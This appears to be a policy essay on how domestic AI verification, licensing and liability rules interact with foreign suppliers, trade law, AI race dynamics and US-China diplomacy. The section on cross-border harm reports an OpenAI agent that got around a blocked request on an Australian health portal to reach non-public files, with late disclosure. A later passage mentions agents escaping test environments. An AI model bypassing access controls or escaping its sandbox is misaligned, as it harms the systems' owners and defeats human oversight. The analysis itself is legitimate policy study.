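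A verification requirement would be stricter than any current AI rule, so it could do more to raise standards abroad, but it would also give foreign suppliers more reason to leave the market. The Commission estimated that its draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17 percent. By comparison, the seL4 proof took several times as much work as writing the kernel.

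A power grid operator cannot avoid domestic rules by moving, but factory owners sometimes can. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that strict rules on autonomous machinery could push some manufacturing to other countries. Buyers abroad can also choose unverified products, and may do so unless they see the certificate as a sign of quality. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand see the EU's CE mark for product safety this way, but buyers in some other regions will not pay more for it.

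Verified AI does worst on the condition that separate versions for different markets be expensive to make. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish early forks, where a company has to collect different data or train a different model for each market, from late forks, where it only adjusts the finished product. Late forks are cheap. For example, when European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla limited Autopilot there through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

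The supplier of a verified grid controller may not even need to fork the product deliberately. The controller's certificate depends on a world model of the British grid, so the proof would not be valid in Brazil. To sell a verified controller there, the supplier would have to model the Brazilian grid and prove the limits again. If no Brazilian customer asks for verification, the supplier can save the money.

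A verified filter is easier to reuse. Suppose a supplier has already developed one for the British market. Fitting it to each foreign grid costs £40,000, and maintaining a second version without it costs £1 million over the product's life. With 20 foreign contracts, the supplier would pay £800,000 to include the filter everywhere, so it would sell one version. With 50, it would pay £2 million, so it would do better to sell a version without the filter abroad. A large foreign market therefore makes separate versions more attractive. But if foreign buyers would pay £25,000 extra per contract for the filter, the supplier would include it for up to 66 contracts.

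The £1 million figure is probably too high for a filter that an engineer can switch off. A requirement that changed how the developer trained the network would be more likely to spread abroad, because a version without the change would require a second training run. Developers may therefore improve safety in other countries least when they choose the cheapest way to comply with the domestic rule.

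Other countries can also copy the law. The 1985 version of the EU's Product Liability Directive influenced the law in more than a dozen other countries, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, although it led to little litigation even in the EU. Multinationals that already comply with a strict rule have a reason to lobby for it elsewhere, since it would impose the same costs on their local competitors. A supplier that had paid to verify its controllers could help a Brazilian regulator that wanted to adopt the same rule.

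### How AI companies have responded to EU rules

Of the ways AI companies have responded to EU rules, worldwide compliance has the weakest evidence. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of the firms that cited the AI Act in their disclosures, 47 percent had headquarters outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company has changed the products it sells outside the EU.

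The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms instead redesigned only their EU services or created special European products. We would expect this from the filter example when separate versions are cheap to make.

Developers have also delayed products in Europe or kept them out entirely. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report without formal peer review, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

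GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Delays have become less common, and none of the models publicly released in the first five months of 2026 reached Europe late. Companies may have built better compliance teams by then. Regulators had also clarified how data protection law applies to language models, and if that reduced delays, a verification rule might also cause fewer withdrawals once suppliers knew what regulators would accept.

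The delays have seldom cut Europeans off from the best models. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but developers there could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans were increasingly using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to reach AI tools that companies had blocked in Europe. A grid operator would find it much harder to get around a block, because an inspector can check which system sends commands to its switches.

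### What trade law allows

Trade law limits how a government can write a verification rule. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not treat imported goods worse than "like" domestic goods, or favor one member's goods over another's. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a product regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety. Under the same agreement, governments should base their regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

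Whether a country may treat verified and unverified controllers differently depends partly on whether they are "like products." WTO judges normally compare the products' physical properties, uses, customs classification and appeal to consumers. In 2001 they considered a French ban on asbestos. Canada argued that asbestos was like the safer fibers that France still allowed. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, partly because asbestos causes cancer, which is relevant to both its physical properties and its appeal to consumers. France could therefore treat the materials differently.

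A government could use the same argument to distinguish a narrow controller with voltage limits from a general agent that might send any command. It would have more trouble distinguishing two copies of one controller when only one came with a certificate. The copies would behave identically, so a panel might well call them like products. But this would not make the rule illegal if British suppliers also had to provide a certificate. The government would then have to show that its evidence requirements were no stricter than necessary to give it confidence in the product.

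Exemptions for domestic firms would cause more legal trouble. In 2009 the United States banned clove and other flavored cigarettes but allowed menthol ones. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American companies made most of the menthol ones. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the two were like products and that the law discriminated against Indonesia. A verification rule that exempted the unverified controllers of established British suppliers could fail for the same reason. So could a list of approved proof checkers that left out equally sound foreign ones.

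These rules cover goods, such as a controller built into imported hardware. A controller that runs on the developer's servers abroad may count as a service. The WTO's agreement on services requires equal treatment of foreign suppliers only in sectors where the importing country has promised it, so a supplier's right to equal treatment could depend on how it delivers the same software.

Governments can also rely on exceptions. One covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Another lets a country protect its essential security interests in limited circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. An ordinary blackout risk would probably not qualify as one, so a grid regulator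 should rely on the exception for life or health unless it fears sabotage.

Enforcement is weak, however. In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminum. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect. A country that wrote a discriminatory verification rule might escape a binding judgment but still face retaliation from its trading partners.

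Government purchasing falls under a separate agreement because the main WTO rules on equal treatment exempt goods that governments buy for their own use. The parties to the Government Procurement Agreement, which include Britain, the EU, South Korea and the United States, must open certain contracts above a minimum value to one another's suppliers. A British public utility covered by the agreement could give verified bids a discount in scoring, but it would have to give verified Korean bids the same discount. China is not a party, so Britain could exclude Chinese suppliers without breaking the agreement.

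Under the agreement, buyers should also describe performance rather than design where appropriate, and accept equivalent products if they have to name a particular one. A tender could therefore require a machine-checkable proof of the voltage limits, but if it asked for a proof in Dafny, it should also accept an equivalent proof in another language. The agreement has exceptions for safety and national security, but a purchaser that treats all verified bids alike may not need them.

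### The American restriction on connected cars

The United States already blocks some foreign software from its car market. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on connected cars, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, in January 2025. The rule bars companies from importing or selling cars' communication systems and automated-driving software if they come from suppliers that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct.

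BIS argued that China and Russia can force companies to cooperate with their security services, and that those services could use a car's connections to steal data or take control of it. BIS first considered six types of vehicle system, including batteries and operating systems, but narrowed the list to two after companies commented. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. Manufacturers with sufficient ties to either country cannot sell new cars containing these systems in the United States, even if they build them there.

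Importers and manufacturers have to declare each year that they comply, which requires them to know who wrote and installed their software. BIS can authorize exceptions. Ford had to ask for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus from China, as AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports. According to Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, Ford developed the car's communication software in the United States, but workers in China installed it.

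China's Geely controls both Volvo and Polestar, but BIS authorized only Volvo to keep selling connected cars. Engadget could find no clear reason for the difference. Polestar is leaving the American market, and a New Jersey dealer has sued it, alleging that Polestar already wanted to leave and used the rule as an excuse. Polestar loses relatively little by leaving, because the United States accounted for only 6 percent of its sales in early 2026, according to ClubAlfa's *Polestar faces US sales ban because of Chinese software*. It now plans to expand in Europe, Southeast Asia and Latin America.

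The car rule shows that a large country can enforce a restriction on imported software, but it did not make Polestar's cars safer anywhere else. It also did not test verification, because BIS restricts suppliers based on who controls them, not on what they can prove. A similar rule for power grids would ban a Chinese controller even if it came with a perfect proof, while allowing an American one that had none.

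A government may reasonably want both kinds of rule. A proof does not cover a hidden radio on the circuit board unless the world model includes it, and BIS says China has already placed malware on American infrastructure networks. But rules based on origin can expand for reasons unrelated to product safety. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes proposed legislation that would add ownership thresholds and could affect carmakers based outside China. Verified suppliers would invest more readily if the regulator kept the safety requirement separate from the origin rules and published the reasons for each decision.

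### Collecting damages from abroad

Liability rules can apply to a foreign developer without making it pay. A victim must find a court with authority over the developer, win the case and then find assets to seize. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey injured his hand in a British-made metal-shearing machine. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the maker in New Jersey because the company had not aimed its business at that state, although its American distributor had sold the machine there.

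Even a successful claim can take years to collect. In 2009, American homeowners began suing Chinese manufacturers over drywall that gave off sulfur gases and corroded wiring. One manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, repeatedly failed to appear in court. In 2014 a federal judge barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings. Taishan returned to court the next year and agreed to a $248 million settlement in 2019. The threat to its American sales may have put more pressure on Taishan than the original judgment, which the homeowners had little prospect of enforcing in China.

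The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to enforce many of one another's civil judgments. It binds the EU, Britain and several other countries, but by the end of 2025 neither the United States nor China had ratified it. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages. That would weaken Weil's proposal to award such damages after near misses, because a foreign developer with no local assets could ignore the award.

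Legislatures can avoid some of these problems by making importers liable. The EU's Product Liability Directive does this when the manufacturer is outside the EU, and many American states let victims sue a seller if the court has no jurisdiction over the manufacturer. Liability gives importers a reason to demand evidence of safety from their suppliers, but small importers may disregard the risk of a catastrophe because they could not pay the full damages anyway.

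If an importer with $5 million in assets sells the unverified system from the earlier liability example, it can lose at most $5 million. Verification would cut the yearly chance of an accident by 4.5 percentage points, which is worth only $225,000 to the importer, far less than the $30 million cost. If the law required the importer to have full cover from a domestic insurer to sell the system, verification would again be worthwhile because it would lower the premiums. Victims could then collect from the insurer without pursuing the developer abroad.

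There may be no importer when an operator downloads software directly from the developer. The operator is then the easiest defendant to reach, since it has valuable assets and cannot move the grid abroad. It can pass some of the cost of liability back to the developer by requiring a bank guarantee or withholding part of the payment until the controller has run safely for several years. A small utility would have trouble imposing these terms on a leading AI company, so a regulator could include them in a standard contract for every utility.

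### Open-weight models and the missing seller

A foreign developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, without a sale, importer or contract, and may earn nothing from the country where the model causes harm. The open-weight rule in the Future of Life Institute's model bill would have little effect on a developer with no assets within a court's reach, so it would mostly burden domestic developers. If they stopped publishing weights, users could switch to foreign models that are free and no safer.

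Governments can still regulate companies that use or adapt the weights. If an integrator builds a grid controller from a foreign open-weight model, the integrator can be the legal manufacturer and apply for design approval. Open weights make part of this easier, because the integrator can keep the version fixed and give the regulator everything needed to rerun the check without the developer's help.

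This does little to stop people who have no reason to apply for approval, such as someone who runs an open-weight agent on a rented server to attack the grid. Regulators could order websites to remove the weights, but copies would probably remain on other sites and on private computers. For these uses, securing the grid offers more protection than suing the developer.

### Would developers move abroad?

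Studies of environmental regulation offer the best evidence on whether strict rules drive industries away. Early studies often found little effect, partly because they had trouble separating the effects of the rules from other differences between industries. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, 2008) used a model to correct for this and examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had increased most. For the average industry, the change in net imports attributed to those costs was equal to about 10 percent of the growth in trade.

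Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the wider literature in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They found that countries that move first can suffer small losses in trade, jobs, productivity and new plants, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. Transport costs, nearby customers, skilled workers and existing investments usually influenced where companies located more than regulation did. Regulation also encouraged cleaner technology, but the benefits to regulated firms did not seem to cover the cost of complying.

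Several barriers to moving a factory matter much less for software. A steelmaker that moves must abandon its furnaces and ship steel to its existing customers, but an AI developer can rent computers abroad and deliver its product over the internet. In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security set up an Australian business to sell strong encryption software written there, because American export controls restricted what it could sell from home. Siegmann and Anderljung expect AI research to leave the EU if European rules cover research and development directly.

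Developers still need skilled staff, investors, electricity and advanced chips, which few places have in large quantities. Moving a laboratory may also mean persuading hundreds of researchers to move their families. A small extra cost probably would not justify moving, but a ban on training powerful general models could, since the developer could not continue its main business at home.

It is harder to tell how much ordinary regulation slows firms that stay. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, describes a survey by The App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed product development, compared with 44 percent of small American ones. The association has an interest in lighter rules, and a delay does not show that a company plans to leave. The American figure also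 suggests that moving to the United States would not free a company from regulatory delays.

A rule on sales gives developers much less reason to move than a rule on development, because they need a certificate to sell in the regulated market wherever they are based. Suppose a British developer could save £2 million a year by moving its laboratory to a country with no rules on development. If Britain replaced its development rules with a certificate requirement for sales, the developer could stay and make the same saving on work for foreign customers. It would have to verify only what it sold in Britain. The change would keep the laboratory in Britain, but would also let it build unverified systems for foreign customers.

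## Are domestic rules enough if rivals abroad build unverified AI?

British laboratories could still build unverified systems for foreign customers under these rules. How much that matters depends on whether the government wants safer systems at home, a verified AI industry that can compete with foreign rivals, or protection from a catastrophe that could start in any country.

Licensing protects domestic safety more than liability or procurement rules do. If the regulator allows only verified controllers on the British grid, unverified controllers in Brazil do not affect the voltage in Leeds. Strict liability is less certain because it depends on the liable party being able to pay, and procurement rules cover only what public bodies buy. All three leave gaps for attackers and for agents that reach the grid through customers' equipment.

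Licences and public contracts create demand at home, but they do little for a supplier that bids abroad against cheaper, unverified products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) helps show this limit with a game in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and buyers abandon a team they discover is careless. If carelessness doubles a team's speed, a careless team with one careful rival takes two thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of safety work and the prize for finishing first, it loses this advantage if buyers find out at least a quarter of the time.

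Suppose only one country checks, and a careless team loses only its buyers there. If half of all buyers live in that country, its inspectors have to catch the team half the time to remove the advantage of carelessness. A country with less than a quarter of the world's buyers could not remove that advantage even if it caught every careless team. Its verified suppliers would need foreign buyers who have their own reasons to value a certificate.

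Protection from a global catastrophe is the hardest goal, and people disagree about whether domestic rules bring it closer.

### Tegmark's argument from self-interest

The case for acting alone has three premises: unverified systems mainly endanger the country that deploys them, a country therefore benefits from its own safety rules whatever others do, and other governments will see the same benefit and adopt similar rules without a treaty.

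Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues against a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards, which would be stricter for more dangerous tools. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show that they controlled it, much as a drug has to wait for approval.

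Tegmark wants approval of AGI to depend on a quantitative guarantee. He points out that regulators already ask for numbers from other industries, and cites limits of a 0.0001 percent chance per hour of jet engine failure and a 0.0001 percent chance per year of a reactor meltdown. For the most dangerous technologies, he would apply the standards to development as well as sale.

In his view, countries adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft for their own benefit and "not as a favor to other nations", so they have reason to do the same for AI. Drug and aircraft regulators later found it useful to compare notes and harmonize their rules, which also made exports easier. He expects the United States and China to start with domestic rules for AI, then harmonize them, and then press weaker countries to join so that companies cannot escape to places with lax rules.

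Drug regulation is a good example of one country's rules protecting its own people even when other countries lack such rules. In the early 1960s, the FDA held back approval of thalidomide, a sedative that many other countries had allowed. More than 10,000 children elsewhere were born with severe defects, while the United States had fewer than 20 known cases. Other countries then tightened their own rules. Britain set up a committee to screen new drugs in 1963, and the European Economic Community passed its first common drug law in 1965. But they acted after the disaster, which would be too late for a catastrophe that nobody could recover from.

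Aircraft are weaker evidence that domestic rules are enough, because they cross borders and their regulators had a treaty to work under from early on. In 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention, under which countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates if they meet minimum international standards.

Tegmark does not assume that the harm from AGI would stay in one country. He calls the competition to build it a suicide race, because both sides lose massively if either one finishes it. This gives a government a strong reason not to build AGI. A domestic rule can therefore benefit a country, but it is far from enough, because the government's own restraint cannot protect its people if another country builds AGI.

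### Harm that crosses borders

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government website without permission. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and public spending. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program, blocked the agent's request for information, the agent got around the restriction and reached files that were not public. It also used three other government websites, but only to read public information.

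The damage seems to have been small. The files held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) still calls the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox. Australia's systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

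Licensing, procurement and liability rules would have given Australia little protection. Neither a licence for AI products nor procurement rules would have applied, because OpenAI had not sold or deployed the agent there and the government was not buying anything. Australia could have sued, but damages for some aggregated statistics would be very small. A better-secured portal would have helped, and so would an American rule on how developers train agents that can use the internet.

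The breach also shows a weakness in replacing development rules with sales rules, because an agent can harm people in other countries while its developer is still training it. A legislature could close much of this gap with a narrow rule, such as requiring developers to keep agents in training off live websites unless a verified filter restricts what those agents can do. Such a rule would slow some research and might mainly benefit foreigners, who cannot vote for it.

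### How much risk a domestic rule could remove

A rule can help a great deal and still fall short, as an invented example shows. Five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent a year. Three of them work in countries that adopt a verification rule, which cuts their risk to zero. Two new projects might then start in countries without the rule, perhaps with staff or investors who left the regulated ones.

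| Situation | Developers that still carry risk | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 9.6 percent | 64 percent |
| The rule binds three developers | 2 | 4.0 percent | 33 percent |
| Two more projects then start abroad | 4 | 7.8 percent | 55 percent |

The rule lowers the risk even with the new projects. But the remaining risk of 4 percent a year is 40,000 times the reactor meltdown limit that Tegmark cites, so nobody who accepts that limit could accept this risk.

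The example overstates the rule's benefit, because no proof would cut a developer's risk to exactly zero. It also assumes that the rule doesn't change the risk from the two unbound developers. If competition made them less careful and their yearly risks rose from 2 to 4.9 percent each, the total would be 9.6 percent, the same as without the rule.

The total risk also depends on whether the developers' risks are independent. If all five trained their models in the same way and shared one hidden flaw, either all of them or none of them might cause the catastrophe. The total would then be only 2 percent, whether or not the rules bound three of them. The real situation is probably somewhere between full independence and a single shared flaw, since developers copy one another's methods but make many of their own mistakes.

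### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a standard model of the worry that developers not bound by the rules will become less careful. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

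A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0, a team does not mind losing to a safe rival. At e = 1, it minds losing to one as much as it minds a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.8. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the follower could then overtake it by accepting a safety level 0.2 lower. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower expects a payoff of s − 0.2 from overtaking and 0.2s from staying behind. These are equal when s is 0.25, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most 25 percent without giving the follower a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is then 75 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

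Small changes to the model show what matters most.

| Change to the example | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| Precautions slow a team down half as much | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| The lead is half as large | 12.5 percent | 87.5 percent |
| A disaster harms only the team that causes it | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| The team that causes a disaster keeps a tenth of the prize | 20 percent | 80 percent |

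The cost of precautions in the model corresponds to the verification cost gap, which one country can lower without anyone else's agreement. If a government pays for better proof tools and publishes them, as ARIA is doing, foreign developers can use them too. This may be the best response a domestic program can make to a foreign race, but the tools would have to work for general systems, and so far they do not.

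Lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 would also help, doubling the leader's safety level to 50 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study developers promising to share very large profits, which would make losing less bad.

A team has more reason to take risks if it expects others to bear part of the harm from a disaster. A country whose unverified agents mostly damage foreign websites is in this position. If a disaster would harm only the team that caused it, its rival can more safely stay behind and wait. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a setback affects only the team that ignores precautions.

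### What happens if the leader binds itself

Surprisingly, the model also implies that a unilateral rule can make disaster much less likely. If the leader's government requires full precautions, the follower wins, but it only has to cut its own precautions to just under 80 percent to do so. The chance of disaster falls from 75 percent to about 20 percent. The leader is still worse off, because its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.16. It would roughly break even at an enmity of 0.5, but it would not gain at any level of enmity.

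The result reverses if a third team is close behind the second. Suppose the third team trails the second by 0.1. Once the rule removes the leader from the race, the two followers compete with each other, and the winner's safety level is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or 12.5 percent. The chance of disaster rises to 87.5 percent. A unilateral rule on frontier development is therefore much safer when one rival remains than when several are nearly level. When anyone can download a strong model, having several close rivals seems more likely.

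These numbers come from a game with one prize, one round and teams that know exactly where they stand. They show which facts matter, but they are not forecasts. They also barely apply to most of the rules in this field. For example, requiring a verified controller on the power grid does not slow a country's frontier laboratories, so the country does not give up any lead.

More realistic assumptions can change the results. *Racing to the precipice* found that teams take more risk when there are more of them and when they know more about one another. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because a team in a single round has to cut corners if it learns its rival is close, while each firm in a long race needs to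 see that the other has slowed down.

Models also differ on whether a large enough danger stops a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk rules out racing, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is. In the second model, everyone suffers from the disaster no matter who causes it. If a rival will build the system anyway, a player faces the same disaster whether or not it races, so only the prize for being first affects its decision.

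The main objection to Tegmark's argument is that rivals abroad could still build unverified AI. Its strength depends on whether restraint at home changes what rivals do. If it doesn't, a government gains little by holding back. The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other chooses. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this case overestimates the rewards of winning, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

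Governments may not weigh the risk this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. It also cites a 2020 survey from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Self-interest would be enough only if every government with a capable project judged the danger correctly before an accident made it obvious.

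### How long a lead lasts

The size of the lead limits how much time a country can spend on verification before others catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one it was catching up with.

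The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap may be almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. For cyberattacks, which matter most to the grid operator, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

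These figures compare open models with closed ones, not countries. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at only 2.7 percent. The two findings are compatible because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

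The lag between frontier and open-weight models matters more for misuse than for international rivalry. Even if a country licenses its frontier models strictly, people who want to avoid the licence can get a comparable open model four to seven months later, wherever its developer is based. That is long enough to fix known flaws in a grid's software, but the VIPER and seL4 proofs took far more work than a team could do in that time, so verification has to start before a dangerous ability appears, or AI has to make verification much faster.

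Thresholds based on training compute may also miss foreign models that catch up. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which took more than ten times as many operations by a rougher estimate. The Future of Life Institute's suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover neither model, and the EU's 10²⁵ would cover only GPT-5. To cover models like Kimi K2.5, even when they are sold directly to a country's citizens, a domestic law would need a second test based on what a model can do.

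### Would acting alone help or hurt?

People who argue that domestic rules do harm fear that a less careful or less democratic country will win the AI race. Tegmark quotes an older proposal by Amodei for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead by "scaling quickly" and restricting its adversaries' access to chips, then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. On this view, a rule that slows the coalition's laboratories gives up the lead that would let it set the terms later. Amodei has since come to favor binding rules on frontier models, so supporting a lead does not mean opposing all regulation.

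Tegmark replies that pursuing the entente would almost guarantee that China raced too, and that the winner could not control what it had built. Who is right depends mostly on whether someone can learn to control AGI before it exists. The winner's identity and values matter a great deal if control is nearly solved, but make little difference if it is far off. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped their test environments in 2026, which supports Tegmark's pessimism about current methods, although those agents were far less dangerous than the systems he has in mind.

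The fear of falling behind is also a weak reason to oppose narrow rules. An unverified controller on the British grid does not help Britain in a race to AGI, and a blackout would set it back. Even a country that cared only about winning would have good reason to verify its power grid, its banks and the computers that hold its model weights. The fear does apply to licences that stop frontier developers from training or releasing their main products, and to liability large enough to have the same effect.

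Other researchers think domestic rules are too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Aguirre wants liability and licensing combined with internationally agreed limits on the computing power that any project may use. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, goes further. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and keep all but the smallest groups of advanced chips in monitored facilities. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 (2023) took about 20 times that many operations.

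In the invented example, such a treaty would apply to the two developers that the domestic rule missed and to any new projects. It would also remove the fear that a rival is racing in secret, if the monitoring worked. The sacrifice would be very large, since the cap would rule out training new models on the scale of many already in use, including some open-weight ones. Governments that do not share MIRI's view of the danger are unlikely to accept it. Ammann turned ARIA's program toward resilience because she expected far less agreement than this to arrive in time.

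Despite these disagreements, domestic rules could still be a first step. A government that already licenses frontier developers has inspectors, records and legal powers that it would need to carry out a treaty. Machine-checkable certificates could also help, because a rival government could check them for itself. But they would work only for claims that engineers can specify, such as what a filter blocks, and would not rule out a secret training run.

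### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose cooperation matters most, have agreed to very little so far. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to hold further talks by November and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described both commitments.

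The September agreement does not require either country to verify, license, test or pause anything. It does not limit computing power or give either side a right to inspect the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gives no start date for the channel and does not define which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. If an American AI agent broke into a portal in Beijing, as one did in Australia, the announcement would not clearly oblige Washington to report it.

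Later meetings added more topics but no limits on development. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This promise would be significant if the governments wrote it down and found a way to check it.

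The United States and China remained far apart at the same meeting. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days earlier, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough from the talks.

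Even the incident channel depends on domestic law, because a government cannot warn another about an incident that its own companies have not reported. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. But both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. OpenAI knew about the Australian breach for weeks before it told Australia.
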